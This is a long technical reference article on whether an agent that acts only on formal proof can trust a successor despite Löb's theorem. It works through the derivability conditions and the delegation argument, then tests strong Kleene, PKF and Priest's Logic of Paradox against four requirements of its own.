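# Acting Only on Proof in Nonclassical Logics That Trust Themselves

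## Acting only on proof, and the obstacle to trusting a successor

An agent acts only on proof if it takes an action only when it has a formal proof that the action leads to a good outcome. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in an exact language. Each sentence is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the proof with no knowledge of the subject. If the action is to build another agent of the same kind, the first agent must prove something about proofs that the second has not yet found. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this. It applies to theories that contain a modest amount of arithmetic and use classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, in which every sentence is either true or false and none is both. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

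Logicians have also built systems that partly escape this limit. Nonclassical logics change the rules of inference. Some admit sentences that are neither true nor false, some admit sentences that are both, and some restrict how often an argument may use an assumption. Other systems keep the classical rules and weaken the arithmetic or the notion of proof. Several of these systems assert a form of their own soundness. Very little literature directly addresses whether an agent that acts only on proof could use one of them, and whether its proofs would still be worth acting on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the underlying problem in a 2013 draft, announced as *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, about "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents much like themselves. Later that year, the mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a way around it in *Paradoxes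 of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, using a logic that lacks one of the classical laws.

### The action rule and its checker

Let the goal sentence G mean that the desired outcome comes about. Its negation ¬G means that it does not, which counts here as disaster. Under the action rule, the agent takes action a only if it has a proof of a → G, "if a is taken, then G". The rule allows the agent to act when it has such a proof but doesn't require it to, so an agent that never acts obeys the rule.

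For example, a controller might be allowed to open the inlet valve of a pressurised tank only if it has proved that the tank will not burst. G is then "the tank does not burst". Before opening the valve a third of the way for ten minutes, the controller must prove "if the valve opens a third of the way for ten minutes, the tank does not burst" from its axioms about the strength of the steel, the present pressure and the greatest possible inflow.

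*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes a design in which one part of such a machine proposes actions and another checks them. The first part, the suggester, receives an observation and returns either an error value or an action with a purported proof. The second, the verifier, checks the proof. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise carries out a default action, called the fallback. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) likewise has the verifier execute the suggested action "if and only if" the proof is valid. Only the verifier and its axioms need to be trusted. The suggester may be brilliant, opaque or badly made, because the agent does not act on a suggestion without a valid proof.

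In the Fallenstein and Soares version, the proof must show that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. Their example of a fallback is "do nothing", which is unlikely to destroy the world. The simpler target a → G leaves out the utilities but keeps the logical difficulty.

The argument for the rule assumes that the checker's system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If the agent takes a, it had a proof of a → G, so a → G is true. Since it took a, G is also true. A designer who believes the system is sound can use this argument from outside the system to approve the agent. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to use the same argument to approve a successor of the same design.

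In classical logic, a → G is false only when the agent takes a and G fails, so a proof that the agent will *not* take a also proves a → G and would license a. This does no harm in a sound system, because if the suggester produced such a proof, the agent would take a and make the proved statement false, which soundness rules out. This argument is this reference's own, and it needs checking again in any logic that alters the conditional or gives up soundness.

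### The delegation argument

Now suppose the action is building a successor, an agent that the first agent constructs or becomes and that acts on its own proofs. Fallenstein and Soares count inaction as a rewrite into an identical agent, so a controller that stays switched on until tomorrow also has a successor.

The first agent cannot vet the successor's actions one at a time in advance. They depend on observations that nobody has made yet, and perhaps on a better suggester than its own. It has to reason about all of them together, from the successor's design. The delegation argument does this in five steps:

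- (D1) If the agent builds the successor, the successor takes some action b.
- (D2) The successor takes b only if it has proved b → G.
- (D3) So b → G, by self-trust.
- (D4) b is taken, so G.
- (D5) So building the successor leads to G.

The conclusion is the sentence that the agent must prove before the action rule allows it to build anything. The agent gets D1 and D2 by inspecting the successor's code, given that doing nothing counts as an action and needs its own proof. Fallenstein and Soares handle inaction differently. In their version, the code shows that the successor either has a proof for what it does or carries out its fallback, and the first agent must prove separately that this fallback is at least as good as the first agent's own.

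D3 is the step from the claim that a sentence is provable to the sentence itself. Here □A means "A is provable in the agent's own system". If the successor uses the same system, D2 supplies □(b → G), but D4 needs b → G. To get from one to the other, the agent needs self-trust, which is the schema □A → A ("if A is provable in this system, then A"), asserted within that system. Because the agent does not know which b the successor will choose, it needs the schema for every action the successor might take.

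The premise "b is taken" does two jobs. In D2 it yields the existence of a proof, and in D4 it combines with b → G to yield G:

1. From "b is taken", infer □(b → G).
2. From □(b → G), infer b → G.
3. From b → G and "b is taken", infer G.

Most readers would pass over this, because ordinary logic lets an argument use an assumption as often as it likes. The rule that permits it is contraction: an assumption used twice need be counted only once. D1 supplies "b is taken" once. In a logic without contraction, the first inference spends that copy and nothing remains for the last. (Again this is this reference's own analysis. The published versions of the argument work in classical logic, where the point never comes up.)

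The agent has to establish more than self-trust. In Soares's version of the argument for agents in a causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which, the parent must prove that the successor runs on checked proofs or its fallback, that the fallback is good enough, that the successor's proof system is sound, and that the parent's action installs the successor's program. He then relaxes the demand about installation, since cosmic rays, breakdowns or other agents might interfere. In a well-behaved environment, an agent can hope to prove all of these conditions except soundness, because they concern code and circumstances. A better environment doesn't make soundness easier to prove, because it is a matter of logic.

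### Löb's theorem, line by line

An arithmetical theory can express facts about its own proofs because a numbering turns every sentence and every proof into a number. □A then abbreviates an arithmetical statement, roughly "some number codes a proof of A". The proof of Löb's theorem uses three properties of this statement, the derivability conditions:

- Necessitation: if the system proves A, it also proves □A.
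- Distribution: the system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Internal necessitation: the system proves □A → □□A.

Necessitation holds because checking a given proof is a finite computation, which the theory can reproduce. Distribution reflects detachment, the step from A and "if A then B" to B. Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B. Internal necessitation is necessitation carried out inside the theory, and in textbooks it is the laborious one to prove. Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, credits necessitation and distribution to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and internal necessitation to Löb. Dowek (2023), in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, notes that proving such properties seems to require more than Robinson's arithmetic, a weak theory without induction, and that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of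 the natural numbers, is enough.

The remaining ingredient is a self-referential sentence. The fixed-point lemma guarantees that for any sentence A, there is a sentence P that the theory proves equivalent to "if P is provable, then A".

By Löb's theorem, if the theory proves □A → A, then it proves A. In the table, "chaining" is the step from "if X then Y" and "if Y then Z" to "if X then Z". The cut rule, which joins a proof of a lemma to a proof that uses the lemma, takes this form for conditionals.

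| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P ↔ (□P → A) | fixed point |
| 2 | P → (□P → A) | left-to-right half of 1 |
| 3 | □(P → (□P → A)) | necessitation, from 2 |
| 4 | □P → □(□P → A) | distribution and **detachment**, from 3 |
| 5 | □(□P → A) → (□□P → □A) | distribution |
| 6 | □P → (□□P → □A) | **chaining**, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → □□P | internal necessitation |
| 8 | □P → (□P → □A) | **chaining**, 7 with the inner conditional of 6 |
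| 9 | □P → □A | **contraction**, from 8 |
| 10 | □A → A | the hypothesis: self-trust for A |
| 11 | □P → A | **chaining**, 9 and 10 |
| 12 | (□P → A) → P | right-to-left half of 1 |
| 13 | P | **detachment**, 11 and 12 |
| 14 | □P | necessitation, from 13 |
| 15 | A | **detachment**, 11 and 14 |

For any A, lines 1 to 9 show that a proof of P would yield a proof of A, without assuming any trust. Line 10 uses self-trust to get from this to "a proof of P would yield A". That is what P amounts to, so the theory has proved P. It can then prove that P is provable, and A follows.

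Löb's proof uses contraction only at line 9, to merge two copies of a sentence that begins with a box. The proof also uses line 11 twice, but line 11 is a theorem, so it can be proved again without further assumptions. Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2016), in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, found that Gödel's closely related argument also needs contraction only for sentences of the form □A. The delegation argument instead reuses a plain statement about a physical event. So a logic that restricts contraction may block Löb's proof, the delegation argument, or both, depending on which sentences the restriction covers.

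Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is a contradiction (⊥). Then □A → A becomes □⊥ → ⊥, meaning "no contradiction is provable", and by Löb's theorem any theory that proves this about itself also proves a contradiction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) derives Gödel's result in this way. Kurahashi shows that the three derivability conditions suffice to prove the theorem when consistency is stated as "0 ≠ 0 is not provable", but not when it is stated as Gödel originally had in mind, as the weaker claim that at least one formula is unprovable.

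### What the theorem does to the agent

The same argument applies when A is "b → G". If the agent's system proves □(b → G) → (b → G), as D3 requires, then it already proves b → G. In the valve case, suppose b is "open the valve fully while the tank is at its pressure limit". A controller whose system includes self-trust for the sentence "if b is taken, the tank does not burst" can prove that sentence by the fifteen lines above. The proof uses no facts about steel or pressure, but the checker accepts it and the controller opens the valve.

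Adopting self-trust only for sentences of the form b → G, and not for contradictions, does little to limit the damage. The resulting system may be consistent, but it proves b → G for every b and so permits every action, which is hardly better for the tank than an inconsistent system. Fallenstein and Soares reach the same conclusion in their setting, where the agent would prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's fallback. This makes the fallback the worst possible policy.

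The alternative is to leave self-trust out. By Löb's theorem, as Weaver puts it, a consistent system can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can prove A. The agent can then use D3 only for actions it could have proved good unaided, which defeats the purpose of delegating. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, therefore cannot use the delegation argument to approve a successor that also reasons in ZFC, however harmless the successor is. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. Weaver adds other cases, including a machine that cannot act on an assistant's report that a proof exists.

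The obstacle also affects an older and better-known design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), which rewrites its own code when it finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) classes it as a "proof-carrying gate". Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a suggester and checker whose fallback is to remain a machine of the same kind. They find that the machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same theory. They also find that it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged, because it cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine's checker might by luck accept a proof for the best possible policy.

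The simplest remedy within classical logic is to let the successor reason in a weaker system. Start with T₀ = ZFC and form each Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the axioms "if Tₙ proves A, then A". An agent that uses T₇ can approve one that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, but after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, where the sequence ends. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory. They also describe an infinite sequence of theories, each of which trusts the next for a restricted class of sentences, but in an endless chain of successors, every agent may leave the task to the next.

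The problem remains under slightly weaker assumptions. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) proves that Löb's theorem still holds when a certain weaker condition replaces internal necessitation. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) interprets the box as knowledge or belief instead of formal proof, and shows that several standard logics of both become inconsistent by the same argument once they allow self-referential sentences.

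A limit on the length of proofs is more interesting, since any real checker has one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded version of Löb's theorem, following Andrew Critch. Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of length at most k", and let φ[k] be a sentence that may mention the limit k. If the theory can prove □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for all large k, then φ[k] has a proof of length at most k once k is large enough. The paper uses this to show that two copies of a program cooperate with each other if the program is written to cooperate when it finds a short enough proof that the other will. The theorem is a problem for the delegating agent, because a single argument that covers every large limit again produces the proof that the agent was only supposed to trust. With one fixed limit, the agent can establish □ₖA → A by searching all the proofs up to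 that length. This search is sound, but it is enormous and repeats the work that the agent wanted to delegate.

### Why intuitionistic logic is not enough

Intuitionistic logic, the most familiar nonclassical logic, does not assume excluded middle, the law that every sentence or its negation holds. Weaver's system uses it, but whatever that system gains must come from another feature, because intuitionistic logic alone does not remove the obstacle. The fifteen lines use detachment, chaining and contraction, all of which intuitionistic logic keeps. No line splits into the cases "A" and "not A" or removes a double negation. The underlying arithmetic is finite computation and induction, which intuitionistic arithmetic also has, so the fixed point and the derivability conditions remain available. An intuitionistic agent can carry out the delegation argument given D3, but it lacks D3 for the same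 reason a classical agent does.

The proof also does not use explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails everything. A system that has self-trust for every sentence and keeps the steps in the table proves every sentence directly, without first deriving a contradiction. Tolerating contradictions therefore does not by itself prevent this result.

### Four requirements

A logic can avoid Löb's theorem and still be useless to the agent, so we need criteria for judging whether a logic is useful. The following four requirements are this reference's own, and the literature does not present them as a list.

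- Delegation goes through: the agent can derive D5 for a successor that reasons as it does.
- A licence excludes disaster: when the agent has a proof of a → G and takes a, ¬G does not come about.
- Licensed actions reach the goal: when the agent takes such an action, G does come about.
- Enough actions are licensed: the agent can find proofs for a useful share of the good actions open to it.

With a sound classical theory, an action meets the requirement about disaster exactly when it meets the requirement about the goal, because exactly one of G and ¬G is true. In logics with gaps or gluts, an action can meet one requirement without the other. An action could avoid ¬G without achieving G if G is a gap, a sentence that is neither true nor false. If G is a glut, which is both true and false, an action could achieve G and also bring about ¬G.

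Both classical options fail. The ZFC agent can safely license many ordinary actions if its axioms are true, but it cannot license delegation to a successor. An agent with full self-trust can license delegation, but it can also license anything else, so its licences don't show that an action is safe.

Delegation also has to work more than once. *Understanding Trust*, a later paper on tiling, argues that a desirable property of an agent usually does not tile on its own, because the successors must also keep every other property that the argument for tiling relies on. If an agent approves its successor using a special axiom that the successor lacks, the successor faces the same difficulty when it has to approve a successor of its own.

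The families of systems that might do better each give up something different in the fifteen lines or in the five steps of delegation:

- Logics with gaps, such as strong Kleene logic (K3), give up line 1 in some cases: "if P then P" fails when P is a gap, and so can the equivalence between P and □P → A.
- Logics whose conditional does not detach, such as Priest's Logic of Paradox (LP) with its ordinary conditional, give up detachment at lines 4, 13 and 15, and also at D4.
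- Logics that accept proofs of both safety and disaster give up explosion, which the table never uses, so they escape Löb's theorem only if they drop one of the marked steps too.
- Logics without contraction give up line 9 and, if the restriction extends to ordinary statements, the double use of "b is taken".
- Logics without cut give up chaining at lines 6, 8 and 11, and they may lose the joins between D2, D3 and D4 as well.
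- Weaver's logic weakens line 10: in place of "if A is provable, then A" it has "if A is provable, then A is assertible", where an assertible sentence is one with a perfect rational warrant.
- Weaker arithmetics and altered notions of proof give up one of the derivability conditions behind lines 3, 4, 5, 7 and 14, or the arithmetic needed to establish it.

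## Truth-value gaps: when safety is neither true nor false

Strong Kleene logic (K3) lets a sentence be true, false or neither (a gap). A compound sentence is true or false whenever the values of its parts are enough to determine which, so a disjunction with one true side is true even if the other side is a gap. The conditional A → B is short for "not A, or B" (¬A ∨ B), as in classical logic.

| A | B | ¬A | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | A → B |
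|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | gap | false | gap | true | gap |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| gap | true | gap | gap | true | true |
| gap | gap | gap | gap | gap | gap |
| gap | false | gap | false | gap | gap |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | gap | true | false | gap | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

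An inference is valid in K3 if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. Detachment is valid, because A and A → B are both true only in the first row, where B is true too. But K3 has no laws, because a sentence whose parts are all gaps is itself a gap. Even "if A then A" is a gap whenever A is. The content of K3 therefore lies in its valid inferences, and as Castaldo and Stern (2020) point out in *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program*, someone who looked only at its theorems would find no logic to discuss.

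This matters to the agent because the action rule requires a proof of a conditional. In classical logic, an agent that supposes it will take a and derives G has proved a → G. In K3, it also needs the premise "either a is taken or a is not taken" before it can conclude ¬a ∨ G. This premise is easy to grant when a is the opening of a valve.

Arguing by cases runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the controller can derive "the tank does not burst" from "the inspector's last report is true", and can also derive it from "the inspector's last report is not true". A classical controller can conclude that the tank does not burst. A K3 controller also needs one of the two cases to hold, and perhaps neither does if the report contains a sentence about its own truth. Proofs of the two *conditionals* would be enough, because even when "the inspector's last report is true" is neither true nor false,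 both conditionals can be true only if the tank does not burst. But K3 does not in general let the controller turn a derivation into a proof of the corresponding conditional.

The remaining licences are as good as classical ones. If the system is sound and the agent takes a, then a and a → G are both true, so by the truth table G must be true. A proof that the agent will *not* take a still licenses a, which is harmless for the same reason as in classical logic. So K3 meets the requirements that a licence exclude disaster and that a licensed action reach the goal, though it may license fewer actions. The main question is whether it makes delegation possible.

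### Partial truth

Gaps look promising because self-trust is naturally a claim about truth, namely that whatever this system proves is true. In classical logic, a language can't contain its own unrestricted truth predicate, because the liar sentence ("This sentence is not true") leads to a contradiction. In 1975 Saul Kripke showed how a language can have such a predicate if some sentences are allowed to be neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) describes his construction as a process in stages. It starts with the true equations of arithmetic and adds compound sentences once their parts determine that they are true. Once A is true, "A is true" becomes true, and once ¬A is true, "A is not true" becomes true. The process reaches a point where it adds nothing more, at which A and "A is true" always have the same status and the liar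 sentence still has no truth value.

Two axiom systems describe the result. Solomon Feferman's KF uses classical logic and describes Kripke's truth predicate from outside. It proves that the liar sentence and its negation are either both true or both not true. It also proves "the liar sentence holds or its negation does", which is not true in Kripke's construction. PKF, which Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten published in 2006, avoids this mismatch by using nonclassical logic throughout. In PKF, A and "A is true" follow from each other. The original system allows both gluts and gaps, but Castaldo and Stern define a variant that excludes gluts and so has K3 as its logic. Feferman complained that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on" in such logics, and PKF is in fact weaker than KF. It proves less transfinite induction (induction along orderings longer than the natural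 numbers), so it cannot prove some arithmetical theorems that KF proves. Carlo Nicolai showed in 2018 that adding the missing induction as an axiom makes up the difference. An agent that uses PKF can therefore lose licences that have nothing to do with truth, but its designer can restore them by adding this axiom.

### Why the obstacle remains

Weaver considers a machine that has proved "A, or A is provable", where A would license an action. Either alternative should be enough, yet the machine cannot infer A. Adding an ordinary truth predicate doesn't fully solve this, because it covers only proofs in the original system and not proofs that use the predicate itself. He adds that a partial predicate like Kripke's "would not do any better", because Löb's theorem rules out any consistent extension that lets one infer A from its provability in general. He makes this point in one sentence and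 doesn't check that Löb's theorem still holds in the changed logic. The check below is this report's own and has five premises.

- **Sentences without the truth predicate have no gaps.** Castaldo and Stern prove this for PKF and all its variants: for every sentence A of arithmetic, the system proves "A or not A", and A together with ¬A yields anything.
- **□A is such a sentence.** It belongs to arithmetic even if A is about truth, and even if the proof of A uses the rules for truth.
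- **So are b and G.** "The tank does not burst" isn't arithmetic, but it doesn't mention truth either. Fischer, Nicolai and Horsten (2017), in *Iterated Reflection over Full Disquotational Truth*, show for a closely related logic that if excluded middle is provable for the simplest sentences of a vocabulary, the classical rules for negation hold for all its sentences. The designer therefore only has to assume that simple physical sentences have a value.
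- **The derivability conditions hold for these sentences.** Two of them concern finite computations, and PKF contains Peano arithmetic. Distribution needs detachment, which is valid here.
- **The self-referential sentence has no gap.** Löb's proof uses a sentence P equivalent to □P → A. If A is b → G, nothing on the right-hand side mentions truth, so P needn't mention it either, and the equivalence is an ordinary theorem.

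In K3, Löb's proof could fail only at its first line, where P might have lacked a truth value. These premises rule that out, and the other lines remain valid. So if the system proves □(b → G) → (b → G), it proves b → G. The logic is nonclassical only for sentences about truth, and the agent's licences are not among them.

A defender of gaps could answer that K3's conditional is the wrong way to express trust. The encyclopedia reports that Hartry Field and others fault partial logics for lacking a proper conditional. Perhaps the agent should instead have a rule of inference that lets it pass from □A to A in the middle of an argument. The same obstacle arises for this rule, and now for every sentence A, with or without a gap. Let Q be an arithmetical sentence equivalent to "this system has a derivation of A from Q".

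1. Suppose Q. Then there is a derivation of A from Q.
2. Q states that a certain finite object exists, so if Q holds, the system can prove Q by exhibiting the object.
3. Joining that proof to the derivation gives a proof of A. So □A.
4. By the trust rule, A.
5. Lines 1 to 4 are a derivation of A from Q. The system can verify that this derivation exists, so it proves Q.
6. Joining the proof of Q to the derivation gives a proof of A.

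The argument uses Q twice and joins derivations by the cut rule, but it never negates A or puts it inside a conditional, so it doesn't matter whether A has a truth value. If A is the liar sentence, the trust rule makes the system prove it. Weaver's remark is therefore right, and it holds more widely than the first argument showed, because even an agent whose goal is about truth cannot have self-trust for that goal. A truth-value gap could help only if it affected □A itself, and that no longer makes sense once provability means that a finite list of symbols exists.

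PKF and its relatives do allow a weaker rule that applies only to theorems. Once the system has *proved* □A, it may add A. If the system is right about finite computations, the rule adds no new theorems, since a proof of A already exists. But it would save work, because a machine that has established that its assistant found a proof of A could act without going through the proof line by line. The rule doesn't help with delegation, because there □(b → G) holds only on the supposition that the successor takes b, and the parent hasn't proved it for any particular b.

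The rule becomes dangerous when it applies to a sentence with a number variable. Fischer and colleagues recall a classical result of Feferman's on this. For any numbers m and n, a system can prove "if n codes a proof of A(m), then A(m)". It checks n and either finds the proof, and so has A(m), or finds that n codes no such proof. It can also prove that every such instance is provable. The rule then turns "every instance is provable" into the general statement, which is conditional trust. A system that used the rule on its own provability would run into Löb's theorem.

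Fischer and colleagues avoid this by applying their rules only to an earlier theory. From a theory T they form a second that may use whatever T provably proves, then a third that may use whatever the second provably proves. Starting from little more than the principle that A and "A is true" follow from each other, two rounds recover all the principles of PKF and more transfinite induction than PKF has, and further rounds reach the strength of KF. They also show that in their logic the two usual ways of stating trust, "if A is provable, then A" and "everything provable is true", are equivalent when stated as rules. In classical theories like KF the two differ, and adding the second makes the theory prove that the liar sentence and its negation are both true. These results make a strong case for nonclassical logic as a setting for theories of truth. But each theory's rules apply only to the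 one before it, so an agent that uses the third theory can approve a successor that uses the second, and the sequence runs out just as the classical one built on ZFC did.

An agent might still have a right to trust its system without proving anything. In *Hypatia's silence*, Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai make a similar argument for mathematics. They use Crispin Wright's notion of entitlement, roughly a warrant that does not depend on evidence, to argue that a nonclassical truth predicate can help justify mathematical claims. Entitlement may give a designer good reason to trust the agent, but the agent can't act on that trust until someone writes it down as an axiom. The agent then has a new system, and the question of whether to trust it arises again.

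### Three ways to lack a licence

An agent that finds no proof of a → G could be in one of three situations, which are easy to run together.

G may be true but unprovable, which also happens in classical logic. The agent then passes up an action that would have reached the goal.

The goal G may be neither true nor false. If the agent takes action a in that case, a is true and G is a gap, so a → G is also a gap and a sound system doesn't prove it. Such a gap is hard to imagine for a physical goal like an intact tank, but easier if the goal is that every safety certificate the successor issues is true. Suppose one certificate contains only the sentence "this certificate is not true", and all the others are true. The goal is then a conjunction of true sentences and one gap, so it is a gap, and neither safety nor disaster has come about.

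Some philosophers treat ordinary predictions as truth-value gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* (2006) traces the idea to a solution that Aristotle discusses and medieval philosophers took up, on which "you will finish this article tomorrow" doesn't become true until tomorrow. Combined with K3, this view would stop the agent from acting on proof in almost every case. When the agent is deciding, "a is taken" and G are both about the future. If both are gaps, then a → G is also a gap, and so is even "if the valve opens, the valve opens". The agent could get a licence only where the future was already settled. This gives a designer a practical reason to agree with W. V. Quine, who objected to giving up the law that every sentence is true or false in order to solve a puzzle about foreknowledge.

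Lastly, the claim that the licence holds may itself be a gap. Suppose the specification is "open the vent exactly when the sentence 'the vent stays shut' is true". This is consistent in K3, as long as "the vent opens" and "the vent stays shut" are both gaps. But no program can behave that way. If the program's test comes out positive, the vent opens. If the test comes out negative or runs forever, the vent stays shut. If the vent opens, the quoted sentence is false and the vent should have stayed shut. If it stays shut, the sentence is true and the vent should have opened. The gap in the specification means only that no behaviour satisfies it. This can't arise under the original action rule, because the test there is whether the verifier accepts a certain string as a proof, and that always has an answer.

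An agent that reasons in the K3 version of PKF can't prove that its goal G is a gap. If G is a gap, then "G is true" is also a gap, and so is "neither G nor its negation is true". A sound system in K3 therefore never proves the latter. KF can prove it with an added axiom that excludes gluts, because KF describes the gaps from outside, in classical logic. The PKF agent observes only that it has no licence to act. It can't use an instruction that begins "if safety is neither true nor false", because it can never prove that the condition holds.

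### Is doing nothing safe?

When the agent has no proof of either safety or disaster, the action rule requires it to do nothing. Whether this is safe depends on the surroundings. Suppose water is flowing into the tank fast enough to burst it in ten minutes unless the controller opens a relief vent, and the controller can't prove that opening the vent will save the tank. The controller follows the rule and does nothing, and the tank bursts. The rule protects against disasters that a licensed action would cause, but not those that an action would have prevented.

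The delegation argument counted inaction as an action that needs its own proof. An agent that finds no proof for any option, including inaction, might therefore have no way to obey the rule. The successor's code then can't guarantee both D1 (it acts) and D2 (it acts only on a proof). If inaction needs no proof, D1 is secure but D2 may fail. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this problem by requiring a separate proof about the fallback.

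Proving that at least one of the two options is safe doesn't help. Let n be inaction. The agent will take only one of a and n, and the conditional for the option it doesn't take is true simply because its antecedent is false. "a → G or n → G" is therefore provable in every such case, even when both options end in disaster. The default is safe if the designer has proved n → G beforehand, or has chosen a better fallback, such as closing the inlet, for which a proof is available. Gaps only add another way for the proof to be missing.

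### Belief and choice when there is no fact

Some choices can't wait for a proof, and an agent facing one has to know what attitude to take toward a sentence that is neither true nor false. Philosophers disagree about what that attitude should be, and some of their accounts suit an agent that acts on proof better than others.

In *Saving Truth from Paradox* (2008), Field's answer is to reject both the sentence and its negation. On his view, rejecting a sentence rules out accepting it, but is not the same as accepting its negation. The verifier does something close to this when it refuses a → G without accepting a → ¬G. Its refusals are arguably too broad to count as rejection, because it also refuses true sentences whose proofs nobody has found yet. This difference doesn't seem to matter for the decision at hand, since the action is unlicensed either way. But it means the agent uses only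 a small part of Field's account, since it withholds acceptance without rejecting anything.

Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, argues that the standard answers about what to believe are mistaken. In classical logic, some sentences about one's own beliefs bring plausible norms of rationality into conflict, much as the liar sentence does for truth. Nonclassical logic can resolve these conflicts, but Caie argues that they return once one adds a standard answer. He proposes instead that if the liar sentence is a gap, then the claim that a rational agent believes it should also be a gap. The obvious objection is that a proof-based agent's accepted sentences are entries in a record, and each entry is either there or not. Caie grants that his view may not fit theories on which every belief is a separate inner state with its own content. He replies that it does fit theories on which a believer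 has one overall state that divides up the possible worlds, and we describe that state by ascribing particular beliefs. He also argues that beliefs of this kind can still explain action. This may work for people, but the verifier stores each accepted sentence separately, which is the kind of structure his view may not fit. The verifier's counterpart of the paradoxical belief is also harmless. "This agent has no proof of this sentence" is Gödel's sentence, a sentence of arithmetic, and if the system is sound, it is true but unproved.

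In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), J. Robert G. Williams proposes that when it is indeterminate which outcome an act would lead to, the agent should settle the matter arbitrarily, act on that, and let the decision constrain its later choices. An agent that settles G in its own favour this way has licensed itself by tossing a coin. This is defensible if the agent knows that G is indeterminate, because neither G nor ¬G is then true and the coin can't give the wrong answer. But an agent reasoning in K3 can't prove that G is indeterminate, so it would also toss the coin when G is false and it merely lacks a proof of ¬G. If the coin then favours G, the tank bursts. Williams's advice is safer when the agent must carry out one of two fallbacks and has no proof in favour of either.

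## Conditionals that do not detach

Strong Kleene logic keeps detachment but has no laws. The Logic of Paradox (LP), which the philosopher Graham Priest proposed in 1979, keeps every law of classical logic but gives up detachment.

LP uses the same tables as K3 but reads the middle value as a glut. A sentence is *at least true* if it is true or a glut, and *plainly* true or false if it is not a glut. "If a then G" is again short for "not a, or G":

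| a → G | G true | G glut | G false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a true** | true | glut | false |
| **a glut** | true | glut | glut |
| **a false** | true | true | true |

An inference is valid in LP if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are. Tedder (2014), in *Paraconsistent Logic for Dialethic Arithmetics*, goes through Priest's proof that the laws of LP are exactly the classical ones. The proof starts with any assignment of values and replaces each glut among the simple sentences with plain truth, so every classical law comes out true. Restoring the gluts can make a law false as well, but it remains true.

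Detachment fails in LP when a is both true and false (a glut) and G is only false. Because a is false as well as true, a → G, read as "not a, or G", is at least true, so both premises hold but G doesn't. Beall (2013), in *Free of Detachment*, points out that LP still allows a weaker inference, from a and a → G to "G, or both a and not a".

LP still has proofs that a program can check. Tedder finds it badly suited to the usual axiom systems, which depend on detachment, but it has a standard proof method, the tableau, which breaks sentences into parts in search of a counterexample. So an agent can follow the action rule in LP. For a single physical act it loses little, because a valve that opens does not also fail to open. If a is plainly true, the first row of the table applies, and a true licence means that G is at least true. (It could still be a glut, which is the subject of the next section.)

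The designer can argue this way from outside, but the agent can't write the assumption down. In K3, the premise "a or not a" is enough to exclude a gap. The corresponding premise in LP, "not both a and not a", excludes nothing, because it is a classical law and holds even when a is a glut.

Defining a better conditional inside LP doesn't work either. *A Note on Freedom from Detachment in the Logic of Paradox* (Beall, Forster and Seligman 2013) proves that no connective definable in LP detaches, except trivially. For example, suppose p ⊙ q detaches, where p and q are different simple sentences. When p is a glut and q is plainly false, p ⊙ q must be plainly false, or detachment would fail. If p is instead plainly true or plainly false, p ⊙ q is still plainly false, because removing a glut never gives a compound a value it lacked before. So p ⊙ q is at least true only when q is, whatever the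 value of p, and it detaches trivially because it entails q on its own.

### Self-trust that the agent can't use

Some LP arithmetics have the self-trust that classical arithmetic lacks. In an essay for the journal *Inference* (2021), Priest describes axiomatic theories that prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic and some contradictions, but not everything. For every A, these theories prove □A → A, which here means "A is not provable, or A". If such a theory proves A, the disjunction follows. If it doesn't, then "A is not provable" is a truth of arithmetic, so the theory proves that, and the disjunction follows again.

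This is D3 of the delegation argument, but D3 is useful only if the agent can detach from it. The following check is original to this reference. Suppose the successor plainly takes b, G is plainly false, and □(b → G) is a glut, so the successor both has and hasn't proved b → G.

- D2, "if b is taken, then b → G is provable", has a true antecedent and a glut for its consequent. It is a glut, so it is at least true.
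- D3, "if b → G is provable, then b → G", has a glut for its antecedent and a plainly false consequent. It is also at least true.
- G is plainly false.

The agent can therefore prove D2 and D3 and still have no proof of G from "b is taken". It can conclude only that G holds, or "b is taken" is a glut, or "the successor proved b → G" is a glut, so D5 doesn't follow.

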